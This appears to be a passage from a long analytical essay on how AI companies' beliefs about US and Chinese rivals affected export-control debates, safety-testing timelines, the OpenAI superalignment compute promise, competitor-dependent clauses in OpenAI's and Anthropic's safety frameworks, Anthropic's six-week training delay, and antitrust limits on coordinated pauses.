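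People have used opposite estimates to defend the controls ever since. In 2024, Tsai said that China was two years behind and named the chip restrictions as one of the causes, which supporters could take as proof that the restrictions worked. Kyle Chan, a China scholar, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs lagged by several months or more, and that export controls and limited capital were holding them back. Amodei, by contrast, argued in January 2025 that the controls mattered more because DeepSeek had come so close. He thought China might match the US if it could get millions of chips, and that the US and its allies might take a lasting lead if it couldn't.

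Others saw how close China was and concluded that the controls had failed, as Huang has said many times. R1 wasn't good evidence for his view, because DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The US didn't ban the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally before then. Liang had also said in 2024 that his problem had never been money, but the embargo on high-end chips.

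The US decision to allow more powerful chip exports to China may have depended on a wrong estimate of Huawei's capabilities. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than any it had recently been allowed to sell there, in return for 25% of the revenue. Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that officials made the decision after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance and could make a few million of its own AI chips in 2026. Six months earlier, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025.

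The officials probably overestimated Huawei. McGuire calculated that month that Huawei's chips would provide only a few percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. In response to Huang's claim that China was "right behind us", Epoch AI found that China's leading developers still relied mainly on Nvidia and that controls on chipmaking equipment made it costly for China to produce enough chips of its own. The case therefore appears to meet the third condition for causation and partly meet the first two, although the evidence for those two is an anonymous account.

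The fourth is doubtful. Trump wanted the revenue and better relations with China, and Huang had lobbied him for months. The administration also argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would be a reason to sell whether Huawei was strong or weak. *The Wire China*'s "Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions", based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes a strategy that had lost direction under Trump, which suggests the policy didn't follow any single estimate.

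### Regulation, distillation and Chinese models

People have also cited estimates of China's progress in debates over regulating AI in the United States. Toner and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated, since China was years behind. They overestimated the gap, but they also argued that China was imposing strict rules on its own developers and that many of its models depended on American research and chips.

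In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, both of which it also wanted for commercial reasons. OpenAI was right that the lead was small, but an executive who uses the gap to oppose a rule also has to show how much that rule would slow American companies down. After Kimi K3, Axios wrote that stricter safety rules could slow American labs just as China sped up, while looser ones could raise the risk of a dangerous release.

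Officials have discouraged the use of Chinese models both because they considered them inferior and because they worried they were good. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. By July 2026, the worry was that Chinese open-weight models were good and cheap enough for American companies to depend on, and Chow lists whether to restrict them in the United States as one of three hard questions facing Washington. Some earlier bans were based on worries about where users' data would go, rather than on any estimate of China's progress. Texas barred DeepSeek from government devices within two weeks of R1's release, and parts of the Commerce Department soon did the same.

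Accusations of distillation, or training on another model's outputs, let people accept that Chinese models were close to American ones while still believing that Chinese developers were further behind. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and Sacks called the evidence substantial. Anthropic later accused Moonshot and others of distilling its models through millions of exchanges. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that the weak security results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the charge. They may fit, because a distilled model can pick up some skills better than others, but a developer short of computing power could easily get the same uneven results without distillation.

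In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting capabilities "worth billions" since 2024. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies did this by buying subscriptions in bulk, and that it let DeepSeek understate its training cost as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst who credits Chinese labs with a more efficient method of identifying which parts of a long text matter. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much each contributed.

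If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models' outputs, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake, and blocking their access should widen the gap. Blocking it would change little if they depend mostly on their own methods. 祁 expects American companies' efforts to limit copying to make Chinese companies rely on their own models, computing power and data, and thinks the US could pull away if AI begins to speed up AI research. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out two months after the agencies' accusation, was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 on the Progress Index. But Moonshot may have done much of the training before any crackdown took effect, so its next models will be a better test of whether blocking access widens the gap.

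## What beliefs about rivals did to safety testing and safety rules

A company that feels pressed by a competitor can test a new model for fewer days, give its safety researchers less computing power than it promised, or publish its safety report late. Outsiders can sometimes measure all three.

Publication dates of safety reports are the easiest to check. OpenAI released GPT-4 and its safety report, which it calls a system card, together in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but didn't publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, 87 days later. In 2025 Google took about three weeks to publish a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor, but outsiders can't examine the tests until the report appears.

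Companies disclose very little about what they spend on safety. They tell investors how much they spend on computing, but usually not how much of that goes to safety research, and their own safety frameworks don't require them to disclose it. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope and results of its tests, but not how long they took or what they cost. An Anthropic officer must ensure that its safety policy gets sufficient resources, but the company doesn't have to publish any figures. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether that fraction fell when a competitor caught up.

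### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. An anonymous member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for severe dangers, said the team had done its evaluations in one week, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal. The employee thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

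The same report quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, who had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. He resigned in February 2024, before GPT-4o launched, so he was describing earlier work.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch of GPT-4o had been stressful for employees, Futurism reports. OpenAI wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model's risks. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place. In the system card, it rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium, just within the limit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that an analysis done after the launch had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards.

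The *Journal* also reported that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference, to draw attention away from it. If so, fear of a competitor probably shortened the testing, but the executives hadn't misjudged Google. The conference date was public, and Google used the event to demonstrate Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could talk about whatever a phone's camera was pointing at, much like what OpenAI had shown the day before.

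With better information, OpenAI might have known that Google wouldn't offer Astra to the public for months. That probably wouldn't have changed the date, because the advantage of going first was the news coverage. OpenAI had shown new voice features that most paying customers didn't get until September, partly because it wanted more time to make them safe. It could have delayed the text model a few weeks too, but it would have lost some publicity.

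### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester, who called the change reckless.

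OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This fits the new version of its safety framework, published four days later. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and uses slower methods, such as laboratory studies, when its internal safety group requests them. It explained that it was releasing models more often because its reasoning models could gain new abilities with less training.

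The comparison with GPT-4 makes the cut look worse than it was. GPT-4 was a big step up from its predecessor, and OpenAI had delayed its release partly to avoid speeding up the race. A company that releases several models a year can't spend six months testing each one, and may not need to if the models are similar. However, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Automated tests are good at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of, but they are a poor substitute for a long search for unknown ones.

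City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Google was a real threat, because its Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place on the ECI on 25 March, 17 days before the report, and held it for about three weeks until OpenAI regained it with o3. Meta's new model was seven months behind, so OpenAI would have been wrong to hurry because of Meta, but there is no sign that it did.

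No published document shows an OpenAI executive citing a competitor's progress as the reason for shorter tests. Even if an executive did shorten tests for that reason, their belief about the competitor was probably correct. If OpenAI's leaders had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro exactly, they would have learned that they had lost the lead, which would have been very unlikely to make them more patient.

### The promise of 20%

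In July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept that promise. Unnamed people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that the team's share never came close to 20%, according to Quartz. In April 2026, the *New Yorker* put the share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, Tech Brew reports.

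The promise was vague, so the shortfall is hard to calculate. It could have meant a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's computing power spread over all four, which averages 5% a year. OpenAI was buying computing power quickly, and if its total had tripled, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been less than 2% of the new total. On the least generous reading, the team may have got close to what OpenAI had promised, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's leaders kept refusing the team's requests.

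Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to Goldman (2024).

OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's questions about the 20%. Replying to Leike's posts, Altman had agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety and promised to do it. In a 2026 interview with the *New Yorker*, he said that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

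Fear of being overtaken is a weak explanation for the broken promise. For nearly eight of the team's roughly ten months, GPT-4 was the best released model in the world, in the middle of the longest lead Epoch AI has found. In most models of the choice between speed and safety, a company with such a long lead has room to be careful. OpenAI's leaders may have underestimated their lead, since they couldn't see what Google and Anthropic were about to release. More likely, they wanted the chips to serve ChatGPT's users and train new models, and would have wanted them even if their competitors had been weaker. No published account says anyone refused the team's requests because of a competitor.

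### Rules that depend on competitors

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to loosen its safety requirements if a competitor took fewer precautions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if, for example, it could help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must normally put strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. But it "could adjust" this requirement if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or the more dangerous "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards.

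OpenAI can make the change only if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

A reasonable argument for this clause is that if anyone can get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model will stop few attackers and still inconvenience legitimate users. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, including Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI.

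OpenAI itself would judge its competitor. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews other developers' dangerous models and "any public evidence" of the safeguards on them. The group may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. OpenAI's top executives then accept or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

Public evidence about a company's safeguards can easily be incomplete. A company may watch for dangerous users without saying how, because that would help those users avoid detection. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI's scored 80 and a competitor's 60. If OpenAI thought the competitor's scored 30, it could lower its own to 40 and announce, sincerely but wrongly, that it was still the more careful of the two.

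The evidence is better for open-weight models because anyone can test them. The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated network attack, and OpenAI could cite a finding like this. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least find out if it uses the clause.

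Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had been the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause developing and releasing its models, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger.

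Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces it with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

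Some promises in an appendix depend on competitors. The most important apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The table compares two of these promises with OpenAI's clause.

| Situation | What the company would do | Mistake that would weaken safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements | Overestimating the rival's capability, or thinking its safeguards weaker than they are |
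| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delays its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead | Overestimating how close rivals are |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can argue strongly that they are safe | Delays its own until it matches their precautions | Thinking rivals' precautions weaker than they are |

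Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor uses, if Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make these judgments. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, they must also publish what they know about those competitors and get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without shares in the company that helps choose the board. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, although neither company needs an outsider to agree with its view of a competitor.

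The weakness of Anthropic's promise to delay is that it applies only when the company has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close. Companies keep their newest models secret for weeks or months, so Anthropic could rarely have such evidence. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment. In a revision that April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it isn't obliged to.

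The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, though this may be a coincidence. That model was about four months of progress ahead of any released one, by scaling01's estimate. Anthropic may therefore have been well ahead of its rivals when it decided it couldn't promise to stop alone.

That doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged its competitors. OpenAI may have had unreleased models that were just as good, and Anthropic was worried about how competitors would behave in future, which nobody could measure. A more accurate estimate probably wouldn't have led Anthropic to keep its old promise either, because a four-month lead might allow a short pause, but the promise set no limit on how long a pause could last.

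### A delay of six weeks

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News reported the delay the same day.

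*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of Amodei's announcement. Amodei said the pause had two aims, to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the pause.

He wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first claim agrees with the ECI. The second slightly overstates the American lead, since Chinese models were only about three to five months behind on broad indexes.

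Amodei delayed even though he knew the race was close. The simplest race models would not have predicted this, because in them developers take the greatest risks when they know they are nearly tied.

Part of the explanation may be that the delay slowed Anthropic's progress less than it appears to. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

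Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A company that starts training six weeks late may well release its next model six weeks late, and could lose customers as a result. But its researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when training starts, so the long-term course of AI development barely changes.

Lifland expects more from another measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of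 office work by three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland's estimate, this one comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent support for his. Both estimated delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped, in his September essay, to gain.

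Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outside evaluators might also be able to detect it, since Anthropic has begun to give them access much like an employee's.

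Estimates of China's position may have made the decision easier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as arguing that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that Anthropic was less worried about Chinese developers because distillation had become harder for them. If Anthropic was underestimating those developers, the mistake led to more caution, as it can for any company in the lead.

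The six-week delay probably didn't depend on a precise estimate of China's lag, since six weeks is short compared with any plausible lag. A much longer delay would depend more on the estimate. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

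### What companies could tell each other

In these cases the competition was real, and knowing a competitor's exact score would have changed little. The companies were less certain about what their competitors would do and how careful those competitors were. In November 2022, OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know that Anthropic had decided against releasing Claude. Both companies' safety rules now depend on how well competitors protect their models.

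Several people in the industry have therefore asked for information that companies can check. Anthropic wrote in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (discussed in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Sutskever and Meta's Shengjia Zhao.

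In September, Amodei proposed that every leading company permanently admit outside evaluators, as some banks do with their supervisors. The evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its safety promises without revealing its research to competitors. In some race models, companies take more risks once they learn that a competitor is close behind, but learning about a competitor's safeguards is less likely to have that effect than learning about its capabilities. Evidence about safeguards would also help OpenAI and Anthropic apply the rules in the table, because they could check a competitor's precautions instead of guessing.

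Even with verification, each company may wait for the others to stop first. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No company paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Competitors can also learn about each other informally, sometimes incorrectly. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. If so, other companies would be overestimating how much the practice helps Anthropic recruit, and that mistake would be making the industry safer.

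An explicit agreement to pause could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. A court could put a joint pause in that category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

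Felstead uses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the risk varies with the design. Under this proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone found a way to make them safe.

If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small because there would be no agreement. This is why Anthropic could delay its own model without asking anyone. A formal contract among the companies would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold up another company's products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, would also prove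 to a court that an illegal agreement existed.

Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, so lawyers might well advise companies against taking part.

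This uncertainty can discourage cooperation much less drastic than a pause. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement instead of condemning it outright. A law that made developers stop at specified levels of danger would work better, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. In June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
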